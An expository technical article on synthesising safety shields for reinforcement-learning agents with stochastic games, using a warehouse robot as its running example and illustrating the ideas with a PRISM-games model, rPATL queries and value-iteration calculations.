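# Shield synthesis with probabilistic model checking for environments that are both random and adversarial

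## What a shield is, and environments that are partly random and partly hostile

A shield is a component placed between an automated decision-maker, called the agent, and its environment. It allows only actions that meet a safety condition. The agent may be a robot controller, a hardware circuit or a program that is still learning by trial and error. The shield requires no information about how the agent chooses its actions, but it does require a model of the environment. The model specifies which situations can arise, what each action can lead to, and which outcomes are unsafe. An algorithm derives the shield's rules from the model and the safety condition, a process called synthesis.

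A delivery robot works in a warehouse where the floor is wet and forklifts with human drivers share the aisles. Its wheels sometimes lose their grip, and it slides sideways. The robot controls neither the slips nor the forklifts. An engineer can measure how often the wheels slip, and that frequency doesn't depend on whether a slip would be disastrous at that moment. A driver, however, acts for reasons, reacts to the robot, and may later behave in ways that no log has recorded.

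One could treat both as random. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) does this for the other vehicles or robots around an agent. Its probabilities come from observing them in small training environments and counting how often each took a given turning, depending on roughly where the agent was. One of the paper's examples is an autonomous taxi, for which a sensible requirement might cap the chance of a collision at 0.5%.

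A frequency averages over conditions in which the risk can differ greatly. Suppose the warehouse logs show a forklift cutting across the robot's path in 2 of every 100 encounters. If drivers do this only when they are running late, and then always do it, the robot faces almost no danger for most of the day and a near-certain conflict at the end of a shift. The 2% figure is accurate as a yearly average but badly misstates the risk at a given hour. Drivers also adapt to the robot. Once they notice that it always brakes, they have less reason to give way, and the 2% figure no longer holds.

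The opposite simplification treats everything as hostile. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) mentions replacing a model's probabilities with an opponent's choices as a way to get worst-case guarantees. This is reasonable for forklifts, but for the floor it means assuming that the wheels always slip when a slip does the most harm. A robot near the edge of a loading dock may then have no safe action left, because even braking could end in a slide over the edge. If the analysis marks every action as unsafe, it can't help the robot choose one.

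So it makes sense to distinguish random inputs from adversarial ones within a single model. Pranger, Könighofer and colleagues (2021), in *TEMPEST*, call this a natural way to model an environment. The analysis takes the average case over the probabilistic inputs and the worst case over the adversarial ones.

### The model and the safety requirement

A *state* describes everything that matters for safety at one moment, such as the robot's tile, the forklift's tile and whose turn it is to move. In each state the agent can take certain *actions*, and its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose among them. A policy may depend on the whole history of the run and may involve randomness.

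If chance is the only influence besides the agent, the model is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It consists of a finite set $S$ of states, an initial state $s_0$, a finite set of actions, and a function $P(s,a,s')$ that gives the probability of moving to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. In one of Pranger and Könighofer's test worlds, for example, an agent crossing slippery tiles slides north or south with probability 0.1, depending on which way the tile tilts.

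A *turn-based stochastic game* adds a second decision-maker, the *adversary*. Each state belongs to either the agent or the adversary. The owner picks an action, and chance then picks the next state according to $P$. Researchers also call this a "2½-player game", counting chance as the half player. The adversary's *strategy* is its rule for choosing actions. In the warehouse, a single adversary stands for all the forklift drivers. A bound that holds against the most harmful strategy also holds against careless or friendly drivers, so the model doesn't need to assume that the drivers mean harm.

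Once the agent has a policy $\pi$ and the adversary a strategy $\sigma$, only chance remains, and every event in the run has a definite probability. Let $U$ be the set of *unsafe states*, for instance those in which the robot has collided or gone over the edge. The safety requirement is then

$$\Pr\nolimits^{\pi,\sigma}_{s_0}(\text{the run ever reaches } U)\;\le\; p \qquad \text{for every strategy } \sigma .$$

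This means that the run reaches an unsafe state with probability at most $p$, whatever the adversary does. Setting $p = 0$ gives absolute safety. A single policy has to satisfy the bound against all of the adversary's strategies, because the robot cannot tell in advance whether it will meet hesitant or aggressive drivers. *Model Checking and Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, 2016) gives the general form of such statements, in which some group of players can guarantee a probability bound no matter what the other players do.

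The probabilities come from *probabilistic model checking*. A program takes the model, sets up equations linking the probability at each state to the probabilities at its successors, and solves them to a stated precision. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on a children's board game in which the players must pick all the fruit in an orchard before a raven gets there, with a die deciding who makes progress. A cut-down version of the game has 90 states and the full one about 22,500. The calculation covers all of them, including positions that hardly ever come up in play.

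Estimating the same probabilities from trials can require a very large number of them. Kwiatkowska gives the example of verifying that an airbag fails to deploy within 0.02 seconds with probability at most $10^{-10}$. To support that bound with 95% confidence by testing alone, an engineer would need about 30 billion deployments without a failure. An adversary adds to the difficulty, because each trial tests only some particular behaviour by the drivers, and ten thousand runs among polite drivers don't show what would happen among rude ones. Model checking looks for the worst strategy directly, but its results apply only to the model. If the real floor is more slippery than the engineer assumed, or a forklift can do something that the model leaves out, the computed probabilities may be wrong even when the equations are solved exactly.

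### Before or after the agent chooses

A shield can intervene before or after the agent chooses an action. A *pre-shield* gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. A *post-shield* checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it if it is not allowed. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) described both, under the names preemptive and post-posed shielding, for reinforcement learning, the kind of machine learning in which an agent tries actions and adjusts its policy to collect more reward.

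Whether the shield acts before or after the agent chooses makes little difference to safety. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple way to convert each kind into the other. A post-shield becomes a pre-shield by listing exactly the choices it would leave unchanged. Converting a pre-shield into a post-shield only requires adding a rule for replacing a forbidden choice with a safe one.

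The choice between a pre-shield and a post-shield affects learning. A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that can accept a restricted list of actions at every step, and not all of them can. A post-shield works with any agent, including one whose policy is already fixed. But if a learner proposes to accelerate and the shield brakes instead, the designer has to decide which action gets credit for what happens next. Alshiekh and colleagues considered punishing the rejected action or giving it the substitute's reward. With either rule, the final policy may still contain unsafe choices, so the shield has to stay in place after training. They also suggested letting the agent rank several actions, so that the shield can try its second or third choice before imposing a different action.

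### The classical shield

The original kind of shield aims at absolute safety. It assumes a model without probabilities, in which an action $a$ in state $s$ has a set $T(s,a)$ of possible successors and the environment may pick any of them. The algorithm starts from all the states that are not themselves unsafe and repeatedly discards those in which the agent has no way of being sure to stay inside the set:

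$$W_0 = S \setminus U, \qquad W_{i+1} = \{\, s \in W_i : T(s,a) \subseteq W_i \text{ for some action } a \,\}.$$

The discarding eventually stops because there are finitely many states. The remaining states form the *winning region* $W$, the set of states from which the agent can avoid danger forever. The shield allows action $a$ in state $s$ exactly when every state in $T(s,a)$ lies in $W$.

Repeatedly discarding states makes the shield look ahead. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) gives the example of a car one metre from a wall, which is safe if it is parked but cannot avoid a crash if it is moving fast. The shield must discard the state with the fast-moving car even though the car has not yet hit anything. Alshiekh and colleagues used the example of a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres per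 second flow in when the inlet valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Their shield blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds at 2 litres per second with no outflow adds 6 litres, which would raise the level from 93 to 99 litres, but from 94 to the full 100.

This shield guarantees that the agent stays safe and never gets stuck. If the run starts in $W$, every allowed action keeps it in $W$, which contains no unsafe state. The agent always has an allowed action, because states without a suitable one were removed from $W$.

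The second guarantee is that the shield restricts the agent as little as possible. This property is usually called maximal permissiveness, where *permissiveness* means how much of the agent's freedom a shield leaves intact. The shield blocks an action only if the action has some possible successor outside $W$, from which the environment can force a violation whatever the agent does. Any other shield that allowed the action could not guarantee absolute safety. It follows that the shield never blocks the actions of an agent that is already safe. Both guarantees are relative to the model. In the water tank, an outflow might prevent a violation at 94 litres, but the model includes the possibility of no outflow.

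Suppose a wet strip three tiles wide runs along the edge of the loading dock, with dry floor on its other side. On the wet tiles, every action, including braking, has a 1-in-1,000 chance of sliding the robot one tile towards the edge. The classical shield algorithm uses only the set of possible successors, so this probability does not affect the result. In the first round, it discards the tile next to the edge, because every action there might end in a fall. In the second, it discards the middle tile, because every action there might lead to the tile it has just discarded, and in the third it discards the tile farthest from the edge for the same reason. The shield therefore bars the robot from the whole strip, even though a robot that starts on the farthest tile and heads for the dry floor has only about a one-in-a-billion chance of ever going over the edge. If the entire warehouse floor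 is wet in this way, the winning region is empty, so no starting point counts as safe.

The strictness of classical shields motivated the later work. Heck and colleagues note that a classical shield blocks every action that leads to a bad state with any positive probability, however small, and so may block most actions. Jansen and colleagues add that a policy meeting the absolute requirement may not exist. The obvious remedy is to tolerate a small probability of failure and block only actions whose risk exceeds some threshold, but then the two guarantees of a classical shield no longer fully hold.

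### From circuits to stochastic games

Shields began in hardware design. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced them to enforce a few critical properties on circuits too complex to verify in full, or on components bought from a third party without source code. Its running example is a traffic-light controller where a highway meets a farm road. The shield ensures that the two roads never have a green light at the same time, that both lights turn red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and that both are red before green switches from one road to the other. Earlier enforcement methods could halt a faulty program or delay its actions until they were shown to be harmless. A circuit must produce an output at every time step, so the shield corrects wrong outputs immediately and otherwise does not interfere with the controller.

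Alshiekh and colleagues applied shielding to reinforcement learning in 2017, still aiming for absolute safety. Jansen and colleagues added probabilities in a paper first circulated in 2018 and published in 2020. Their model was an MDP, so it represented the other vehicles only by their average behavior.

Chen, Forejt and colleagues presented *PRISM-games*, a model checker for stochastic games, in 2013. Such a model checker finds a good strategy for a player, but a shield needs a list of every acceptable action in every state. According to Pranger and Könighofer, PRISM-games has no built-in way to export such lists. Tempest (2021) was the first tool that could synthesise shields, and it handled stochastic games from the start. Pranger and colleagues tested it on warehouse floor plans where a robot had to avoid colliding with other robots. The largest model had 186,624 states.

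For games, however, Tempest at first lacked *sound* algorithms, meaning ones whose stated bounds always hold for the model. Pranger and Könighofer added them in 2026, along with TempestPy, a library that connects Tempest to standard reinforcement-learning software. One of their two demonstrations has slippery tiles beside lava. The other has an opponent that tries to catch the agent. In that test, the shielded agent soon learned to reach its goal, while the unshielded agent kept getting caught. But the opponent followed a fixed patrol route, so it was much milder than the adversary used to compute the shield's risks.

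## Writing the environment down as a game

An engineer has to model the warehouse as a turn-based stochastic game before a model checker can analyze it. The engineer decides what a state records, which uncertain events to treat as random and which to assign to the adversary, who moves when, what each side can see, and what counts as failure.

### What a state records

A first list of variables for the delivery robot might include its tile, speed, load and battery level, the parcel's destination, and the forklift's tile and speed. A variable has to stay if it helps determine whether a state is unsafe, or if it affects what can happen next to another variable that stays. The tiles and speeds therefore stay. The destination can be dropped because it affects which action the robot chooses, and the analysis has to cover every action the robot could take anyway. A heavy load lengthens the braking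 distance, so the load should stay if the extra distance can turn a near miss into a collision.

Dropping variables matters because each one multiplies the number of states. Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026), in *Shielded Analysis*, model an attack on a network of five computers, each in one of five conditions such as clean, compromised or isolated. That gives $5^5 = 3{,}125$ combinations. The model also records whose turn it is (2 values), the status of the safety requirement (6) and how much of a limited budget the attacker has used (4), which brings the total to 150,000 states. A sixth computer would raise it to 750,000.

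When the model is coarser than reality, the shield must translate sensor readings into model states. In Pranger and Könighofer's software, which can also generate complete models for a family of grid worlds, the user supplies this translation as a short function. It discards irrelevant features and rounds continuous values where necessary. Rounding can hide a danger, because it may assign a robot 10 centimetres from the edge of the loading dock and one 90 centimetres from it to the same tile. The model must then allow for whatever could happen to either robot.

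### Chance or the adversary

The manual of PRISM, the model checker that PRISM-games extends, recommends nondeterministic choices (choices without probabilities) for decisions the user wants to optimise and for an unknown environment. A shield needs a more precise test than "unknown". The engineer can model an event as random if they can give its probability for each state and action, and if that probability holds whatever the agent does, including earlier in the run. Otherwise, the adversary controls the event.

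The probability may differ from one action to another, as long as the model lists each value. In an example on the PRISM-games website, two users share a wireless channel. A message gets through with probability 0.9 if only one user transmits and 0.75 if both do. Interference is still treated as chance, because the probability depends only on the users' choices.

The forklift drivers fail the test because they adapt to the robot. Adding a variable to the state can sometimes make it possible to model such behavior with probabilities. If a driver's willingness to give way depended only on how often the robot had braked that day, the engineer could record that count in the state and measure how often drivers give way at each count. This would require enough logged encounters at every count, and it would stop working as soon as drivers started telling each other about the robot.

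A single entity can be modeled partly as a player and partly as a random process. Chen and colleagues give the example of a futures market with two investors. The market can bar an investor from investing in a given month, which they model as a player's decision, while they model share prices as moving at random.

Some events fall between random and adversarial because the engineer knows only a range for their probability. The wheels, for example, may slip between 5% and 15% of the time, depending on when someone last mopped the floor. The engineer can then let the adversary pick the probability from that range, which gives it less power than picking the outcome.

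If the engineer models a truly random event as the adversary's choice, the computed bound still holds, because the adversary could pick each outcome with the same probability as chance. However, the bound may be too high to be useful. If the engineer models a driver's decision as random, the bound may be false.

### Who moves first, and who sees what

Robots and forklifts move at the same time, but in a turn-based game one of them has to go first. Modelers often handle this with a scheduling module, a part of the model that only records whose turn it is. *PRISM-games* (Kwiatkowska, Parker and Wiltsche, 2017) uses one for three robots on a grid of six locations, one of which has room for only one robot at a time. The robots move in a fixed sequence, so each robot's move can depend on where the earlier ones have just gone.

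That knowledge can change the result completely. In the game of matching pennies, as *Dicey Games* (2026) tells it, two players called Ada and the Devil each declare heads or tails at the same moment. Ada wins if the declarations agree. The best she can do is to win with probability 1/2. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems*, give the standard way to find such values, a linear programme. If Ada says heads with probability $x_H$ and tails with probability $x_T$, it reads

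$$\text{maximise } v \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_H \ge v,\quad x_T \ge v,\quad x_H + x_T = 1,\quad x_H, x_T \ge 0 .$$

The first constraint concerns Ada's chance of winning if the Devil says heads, and the second her chance if the Devil says tails. Since the two probabilities add up to 1, the smaller can't exceed 1/2, and Ada reaches that value by tossing a coin. If the players take turns instead, Ada always wins when the Devil declares first and always loses when she does, even if she tosses a coin, because the Devil hears the result before choosing. The value of the game is therefore 0, 1/2 or 1, depending on what each player knows when declaring.

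Suppose the robot and a forklift enter a two-lane stretch of aisle and collide if they pick the same lane. The lowest collision probability the robot can guarantee is 1 if the driver sees the robot's choice before choosing, 1/2 if both choose at once, and 0 if the robot sees the driver's choice before choosing.

An adversary that sees the agent's move can always ignore it, so letting the adversary move second never lowers the risk. A turn-based model in which the adversary responds to the agent is therefore a cautious way to approximate simultaneous moves. Reversing the order gives the robot information that it won't have on the warehouse floor. When the real order is unknown, the model can let the adversary choose it. In Chen and colleagues' model, for example, the market chooses the order in which the two investors decide.

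PRISM-games can also analyse simultaneous moves, which Kwiatkowska and colleagues recommend as more realistic for agents that act without knowing each other's choices. This takes more computation, and the best policy may have to be random. That is a problem for a shield that gives the agent only a list of allowed actions, because the list doesn't say how often to choose each one. In the two-lane aisle, a robot that picks "left" or "right" with equal probability is safe half the time, but a driver who knows that the robot always picks "left" can always hit it.

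Turn-based tools normally assume that both sides see the whole state. This assumption is cautious about the adversary but optimistic about the agent. If a shelf hides the forklift from the robot's camera, a policy that brakes exactly when the forklift is behind the shelf looks excellent in the model, but the robot can't carry it out. Game models with hidden information exist, but they are much harder to solve.

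### A robot at a crossing

The calculations from here on use a small game. The robot is at a crossing of two aisles, and another vehicle is approaching. In this state, $s_0$, the robot can choose "around" or "cross". Going around ends in a crash with probability 0.01 and otherwise at the goal. If the robot chooses "cross", the other vehicle either yields or advances. If it yields, the robot crashes with probability 0.02 and otherwise reaches the goal. If it advances, the game moves to state $s_1$, where the two are close together in the crossing. There the robot can "brake", which ends in a crash with probability 0.1 and otherwise takes it back to $s_0$, or "accelerate", which ends in a crash with probability 0.3 and otherwise at the goal.

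The crash probabilities stand for slips on a wet floor at a measured rate, so they belong to chance. The decision to yield or advance belongs to the adversary, who makes it after seeing the robot set off. Using the notation in PRISM-games' *Modelling Language*, the tool's online guide, the whole game fits in a few lines:

```
smg

player robot
  [around], [cross], [brake], [accelerate]
endplayer

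player vehicle
  [yield], [advance]
endplayer

module crossing
  // 0: s0   1: s1   2: vehicle decides   3: goal   4: crash
  s : [0..4] init 0;

  [around]     s=0  -> 0.01 : (s'=4) + 0.99 : (s'=3);
  [cross]      s=0  -> (s'=2);
  [yield]      s=2  -> 0.02 : (s'=4) + 0.98 : (s'=3);
  [advance]    s=2  -> (s'=1);
  [brake]      s=1  -> 0.1  : (s'=4) + 0.9  : (s'=0);
  [accelerate] s=1  -> 0.3  : (s'=4) + 0.7  : (s'=3);
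  [done]       s>=3 -> true;
endmodule

label "crash" = (s=4);
```

The keyword `smg` stands for stochastic multi-player game. Each line with an arrow is a command, which has an action label in square brackets, then a condition on the current state, then the possible updates with their probabilities. The notation `s'` means the value of `s` after the step. The last command leaves the state unchanged once the robot has crashed or reached the goal.

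The `player` blocks divide the actions between the two players, and PRISM-games uses this division to determine who controls each state. Neither player owns `done`, which is allowed as long as no state has more than one unowned transition. Games with simultaneous moves use the keyword `csg`, and each player controls whole modules. A command can then list one action from each player, so its update depends on the combination.

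This example also shows that the calculated risk can depend heavily on whether the vehicle's decision is treated as random or adversarial. Suppose the engineer had found in the logs that vehicles advance in 2 of 100 encounters, and had made the decision random. The risk of crossing would then be about 0.022, compared with 0.109 against a vehicle that advances whenever doing so causes harm.

### Stating the property

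PRISM-games takes its properties in a logic called rPATL, short for probabilistic alternating-time temporal logic with rewards. A formula starts by naming a *coalition*, the players who work together, in double angle brackets. All the others play against them. For the crossing, a requirement that allows at most one crash in twenty runs is

```
<<robot>> P<=0.05 [ F "crash" ]
```

Here `F` means "eventually". The formula expresses the safety requirement for a stochastic game with $p = 0.05$, and it is true if the robot has a policy that meets it. Replacing the bound with a question mark gives a number instead of a yes or no:

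```
<<robot>> Pmin=? [ F "crash" ]
```

The answer is the lowest crash probability that the robot can guarantee. If there are more than two players, the tool merges the coalition into one player and everyone else into another. It therefore treats three forklift drivers outside the coalition as a single, perfectly coordinated opponent.

Other formulas add a task to the safety condition. One from Kwiatkowska, Parker and Wiltsche requires a robot to reach its goal within 10 steps, without passing through a hazard first, with probability at least 0.75. A shield usually needs only `F "crash"`, because the agent pursues the task on its own.

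`F` without a number covers the whole run, while `F<=k` covers only the first $k$ transitions, including the vehicle's moves. The three robots take turns, so the 10-step formula covers three or four moves by each.

A short horizon can make a dangerous action look safe. With $k = 1$, crossing is the best action because its risk is 0, since nothing can go wrong until the vehicle has moved, while going around has risk 0.01. With $k = 3$, the horizon includes the vehicle's advance and the robot's braking, and the risk of crossing rises to 0.1. The best choice at $s_0$ therefore depends on how many steps remain, so PRISM-games returns a policy with memory for bounded properties. For unbounded properties, the policy needs only the current state.

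The unbounded version suits runs that end, as the crossing does, or that can reach a place with no further danger. It's useless for a robot on permanent duty that faces even a tiny unavoidable risk every hour. The robot will eventually crash with probability 1, whatever it does, so every action gets the same score. A bound of one shift or one delivery separates good actions from bad ones. In a code example for their library, Pranger and Könighofer use a horizon of 15 steps.

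### Limiting an adversary that is too strong

The vehicle at the crossing may advance every time the robot tries to cross, all day long. If the engineer has good reason to rule this out, for instance because a dispatcher steps in after two such incidents, the model can include the limit. It needs a counter and a stricter condition on one command:

```
n : [0..2] init 0;   // times the vehicle has advanced
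[advance] s=2 & n<2 -> (s'=1) & (n'=n+1);
```

While the vehicle still has an advance left, crossing is as risky as before. After the second advance it can only yield, and the risk of crossing falls to 0.02.

Hsain and Almuhammadi treat such limits in general. In their example network, the attacker can take a computer offline with a "Destroy" move, but only twice per run. The defender must keep at least three computers running and never let the database and the backup server be in trouble at the same time. The algorithm removes every attacker move that would break the limit, then computes the winning region as usual. They prove that restricting the adversary in this way can only enlarge the winning region or leave it unchanged. The proof follows the algorithm round by round. A state where the adversary moves is lost if any available move leads to a state already lost, so removing moves can't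 cause more states to be lost. In their example, the winning region has 20,526 states when the attacker can destroy without limit and 23,730 with the limit of two.

Their games contain no chance events, but the reasoning carries over to probabilities. In a stochastic game, the adversary picks the move with the highest risk, so removing some of its moves can't raise that risk. Removing the agent's moves can raise it, because the agent may lose its safest option. Hsain and Almuhammadi therefore require that nothing the defender does can break the limit on the attacker.

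Keeping the forbidden moves and marking the states they lead to as unsafe gives wrong answers, because the adversary wins by reaching an unsafe state and could therefore win by breaking its own rule. In the network game, the attacker could eventually use "Destroy" a third time from any position, so the algorithm would classify every position as lost. At the crossing, a third advance would count as a crash, so the computed risk of crossing after two advances would be 1 instead of the correct 0.02.

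A guarantee computed under a restriction holds only while the restriction does. It is safe to assume a top speed set by the forklift's motor, but less safe to assume a limit that depends on a dispatcher's vigilance. If a vehicle advances a third time, the computed risks no longer apply because the model doesn't include that event.

The result on restrictions also concerns guarantees rather than how well a learning agent performs. When Hsain and Almuhammadi trained attackers and defenders against each other, the defender facing unlimited "Destroy" moves at first did best of the five test cases. It had more than 75% of the computers clean within the first hundred rounds of training, and fell behind the defender facing a restricted attacker only after about 1,800 rounds. "Destroy" never reduces the number of clean computers, so an attacker still experimenting with it did less damage than one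 that had run out of such moves. The early rounds of training are therefore a poor test of whether a restriction helps.

### Common mistakes and how they show

PRISM-games catches some errors by itself. If the engineer gives the robot a "honk" action in the state where the vehicle decides, the tool stops with an error because both players own transitions in the same state. It also checks for states with no moves, which a restriction can create by removing an adversary's last move.

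A wrong query runs without complaint. In ordinary PRISM models where every choice belongs to the environment, the worst-case probability of failure is `Pmax`, and out of habit an engineer may write the same here. The starting state of the crossing gives these results for `F "crash"`:

| Query | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `<<robot>> Pmin=?` | 0.01 | lowest crash probability the robot can guarantee |
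| `<<robot,vehicle>> Pmin=?` | 0.01 | the same, if the vehicle cooperates |
| `<<robot>> Pmax=?` | 0.02 | highest crash probability the robot can force, if the vehicle tries to prevent a crash |
| `<<>> Pmin=?` | 1 | crash probability if both sides try to crash |

Only the last result looks suspicious. Wrongly including the vehicle in the coalition doesn't change the result in the starting state, where going around carries a risk of 0.01 either way. It does change the risk of crossing, which comes out as 0.02 instead of 0.109, so checking individual actions as well as the starting state helps catch this error. *Automated Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, by Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, relies on a theorem that provides another check. The lowest probability one side can guarantee equals the highest the other side can force, so `<<vehicle>> Pmax=?` should also return 0.01.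 If it doesn't, the model probably contains a third player that the engineer forgot, since that player opposes the robot in one query and helps it in the other.

The engineer can find errors in the model by varying it or comparing it with data. If a new restriction on the adversary raises any risk, the engineer has probably encoded the forbidden moves as unsafe states. If swapping the order of two moves changes the result a lot, as in matching pennies, the engineer needs to justify the order from the real system. Risks close to 1 for every action suggest that the adversary controls something that should be random, or that the horizon is unbounded for a robot that never finishes.

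A variable is missing from the model if the logs contain clearly different crash rates for situations that the model counts as one state, such as those with heavy and light loads. An event was wrongly modeled as random if its frequency changes after the agent gets a new policy. If drivers yielded in 98 of 100 encounters with the old robot software and in 80 of 100 with the new one, the model should assign their decision to the adversary. This change can be detected only after the new policy has been running for a while with a shield that underestimated the risks.

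## Computing the worst-case risk of each action

For the crossing, PRISM-games returns 0.01, the crash risk at $s_0$ if the robot plays as safely as possible. A shield also needs the risk of each action, because the agent may propose any of them.

The *state risk* $r(s)$ is the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from $s$ when the agent plays as safely as possible and the adversary as harmfully as possible. The *action risk* $r(s,a)$ is the same probability when the agent takes action $a$ first and then plays as safely as possible.

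### The risk equations

Each state's risk depends on the risks of the states that can follow it:

$$r(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is unsafe}\\[2pt] \min_a r(s,a) & \text{if the agent moves in } s\\[2pt] \max_a r(s,a) & \text{if the adversary moves in } s\end{cases}\qquad\quad r(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,r(s').$$

The agent picks the action with the lowest risk, the adversary picks the one with the highest, and chance averages over its outcomes. If $v$ is the state in which the other vehicle decides whether to yield or advance, the equations for the crossing are

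$$r(s_0)=\min\{0.01,\; r(v)\},\qquad r(v)=\max\{0.02,\; r(s_1)\},\qquad r(s_1)=\min\{0.1+0.9\,r(s_0),\; 0.3\}.$$

Crossing has a risk of at least 0.1, because the vehicle can make it at least as risky as $s_1$, where the risk is at least 0.1. Going around is safer, so $r(s_0)=0.01$. Braking then has risk $0.1+0.9\times 0.01=0.109$, which is lower than the risk of accelerating, so $r(s_1)=0.109$. The vehicle maximizes the risk by advancing, so $r(v)=0.109$ too. The action risks are 0.01 for going around, 0.109 for crossing, 0.109 for braking and 0.3 for accelerating.

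If the vehicle instead advanced with probability 0.5, the risk at $v$ would be the average over its two moves rather than the maximum, and crossing would have risk $0.5\times 0.02+0.5\times 0.109=0.0645$. A shield that blocks every action with a risk above 0.1 would allow crossing in that MDP but block it in the game, where the risk is 0.109.

The equations can have more than one solution. For example, a robot at the goal stays there, so the goal's equation is $r(\text{goal})=r(\text{goal})$, which any probability satisfies. The correct value is 0, the smallest. In general, the true risks are the *least* solution, which is lowest at every state. Any larger solution includes risk that doesn't come from any possible crash. A program can first use a graph search to find the states from which no path leads to a crash, and set their risks to 0.

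### Why neither side needs memory or randomness

The equations assign one number to each state, regardless of what happened earlier in the run. This is justified because, in a turn-based game about reaching a set of states, each side has a best strategy that is *memoryless* (it depends only on the current state) and *deterministic* (it involves no randomness). Křetínský, Ramneantu and colleagues (2020) rely on this standard result in *Comparison of Algorithms for Simple Stochastic Games (Full Version)*.

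Memory doesn't help because the state already records everything that affects the future. If going around is the safest choice the first time the robot stands at $s_0$, it is still the safest the fifth time. This no longer holds if there is a deadline.

Choosing randomly doesn't help the robot here because a coin toss between two actions only averages their risks. Tossing a coin once between going around and crossing, then playing as safely as possible, gives a risk of $0.0595$, which is worse than going around. In the two-lane aisle, a coin toss helped the robot only because the driver had to choose without seeing the result, which can't happen in a turn-based game.

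This leaves finitely many strategies to consider. At the crossing, the robot has four policies and the vehicle has two strategies, so one could check all eight combinations. But an agent with 30 states and two actions in each would have more than a billion policies.

### Value iteration

The usual method, *value iteration*, avoids this enumeration. It starts by assigning 1 to every unsafe state and 0 to every other state. Each round then computes new numbers by inserting the current ones into the right-hand sides of the equations. After $n$ rounds, the number at a state is the worst-case risk of a crash within $n$ moves. It therefore never falls from one round to the next and never exceeds the true risk.

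| Round | $s_0$ | $v$ (risk of crossing) | $s_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.109 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.109 | 0.109 |

A fifth round changes nothing, so these are the exact risks. In most models, the numbers approach the exact risks without ever reaching them, so the traditional rule is to stop when a round changes the numbers very little.

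This rule can fail at the crossing. Between rounds 2 and 3, the risk of crossing doesn't change, and the largest change anywhere is 0.009. A program that stops when all changes are below 0.01 would stop after round 3 and report a crossing risk of 0.1. With a threshold of 0.1, the shield would let the robot cross, although the true risk is 0.109.

The error can be much larger. Suppose a robot's wheels are spinning in a puddle at the edge of the loading dock. Each second it stays stuck with probability 0.98, gets free with probability 0.01 and slides over the edge with probability 0.01. Its risk is 1/2, since falling and getting free are equally likely. Value iteration gives 0.01, then 0.0198, then about 0.0294. The remaining error is always 49 times the latest increase, so a program that stops when the increase drops below 0.001 reports about 0.45. If the robot instead stays stuck with probability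 0.9999 and has probability 0.00005 of each other outcome, its risk is still 1/2, but the same program stops after one round and reports 0.00005.

Kelmendi, Krämer and colleagues (2018), in *Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games*, noted that the tools of the time stopped in this way and could return arbitrarily wrong results. The only alternative with a guarantee was to run a fixed number of iterations and then round the result, but that number grows exponentially with the size of the model, so this is infeasible even for small games.

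In practice, the simple rule does better than these examples suggest. Azeem, Evangelidis and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic and Topological Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games*, report that it gave a sufficiently precise answer in all the realistic case studies available to them. But a user can't tell from the output whether the answer for a new model is precise enough. When it isn't, the rule underestimates the risk, which can lead a shield to allow dangerous actions.

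### Adding an upper bound

*Bounded value iteration* keeps a lower and an upper bound on the true risk of each state. The upper bounds start at 1, except at states that can't lead to a crash, and the program updates both bounds with the same equations. It stops when the gap between them is smaller than the precision the user asked for. If someone interrupts it earlier, the result can be off by at most the gap at that moment.

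At the crossing, the upper bound on the risk of crossing is 1 after the first round, 0.3 after the second and 0.109 after the third. The lower bound reaches the same value after the fourth round. A shield that uses the upper bound with a threshold of 0.1 blocks crossing after every round.

This method works unchanged for the crossing, but loops can stop the upper bound from falling. Researchers solved this problem for MDPs in 2014, and Kelmendi and colleagues solved it for games in 2018. Tools were slower to adopt the solutions. In 2020, Křetínský and colleagues found that the released PRISM-games 3.0 offered only value iteration without guarantees for this kind of game, and Tempest did not gain sound algorithms for games until 2026.

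### Loops that keep the upper bound too high

Suppose the robot can also wait at $s_0$, which leaves everything as it was. A robot that waits forever never crashes, so the true risk at $s_0$ falls to 0. The equation becomes

$$r(s_0)=\min\{\,r(s_0),\;0.01,\;r(v)\,\},$$

and every number from 0 to 0.01 satisfies it. The lower bound stays at 0, which is correct. The upper bound drops to 0.01 in the first round and then stays there, because the upper bound for waiting is just the previous upper bound for $s_0$. The error spreads to the other actions. Braking and crossing now have a true risk of 0.1, but their upper bounds stay at 0.109. A program asked for a precision of 0.001 never finishes.

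Such a loop is called an *end component*. It consists of a set of states and some of the actions available in them. These actions can lead from any state in the set to any other but never out of the set, so the run stays there forever if both sides use only these actions. The route from $s_0$ through $v$ and $s_1$ back to $s_0$ isn't an end component, because braking has a 10% chance of ending in a crash.

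Only some end components can make the upper bound get stuck. To identify them, Kelmendi and colleagues compare the least risky exit that the agent controls with the most risky exit that the adversary controls. If the agent's exit is riskier, every number between the two risks solves the equations inside the end component, and the upper bound can get stuck. In the waiting loop, the agent's best exit has risk 0.01 and the adversary controls no exit, which counts as risk 0, so the false solutions range from 0 to 0.01.

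The program can fix this by *deflating* the upper bounds. A run that stays in an end component forever never crashes, unless the component is unsafe. The agent can always choose to stay, so only the adversary has a reason to leave. No state in the component can therefore be riskier than the adversary's riskiest exit, and the program can lower all the upper bounds there to that level. At $s_0$, the upper bound drops from 0.01 to 0. The upper bounds for braking and crossing then fall to 0.1 over the next rounds, which closes the gap.

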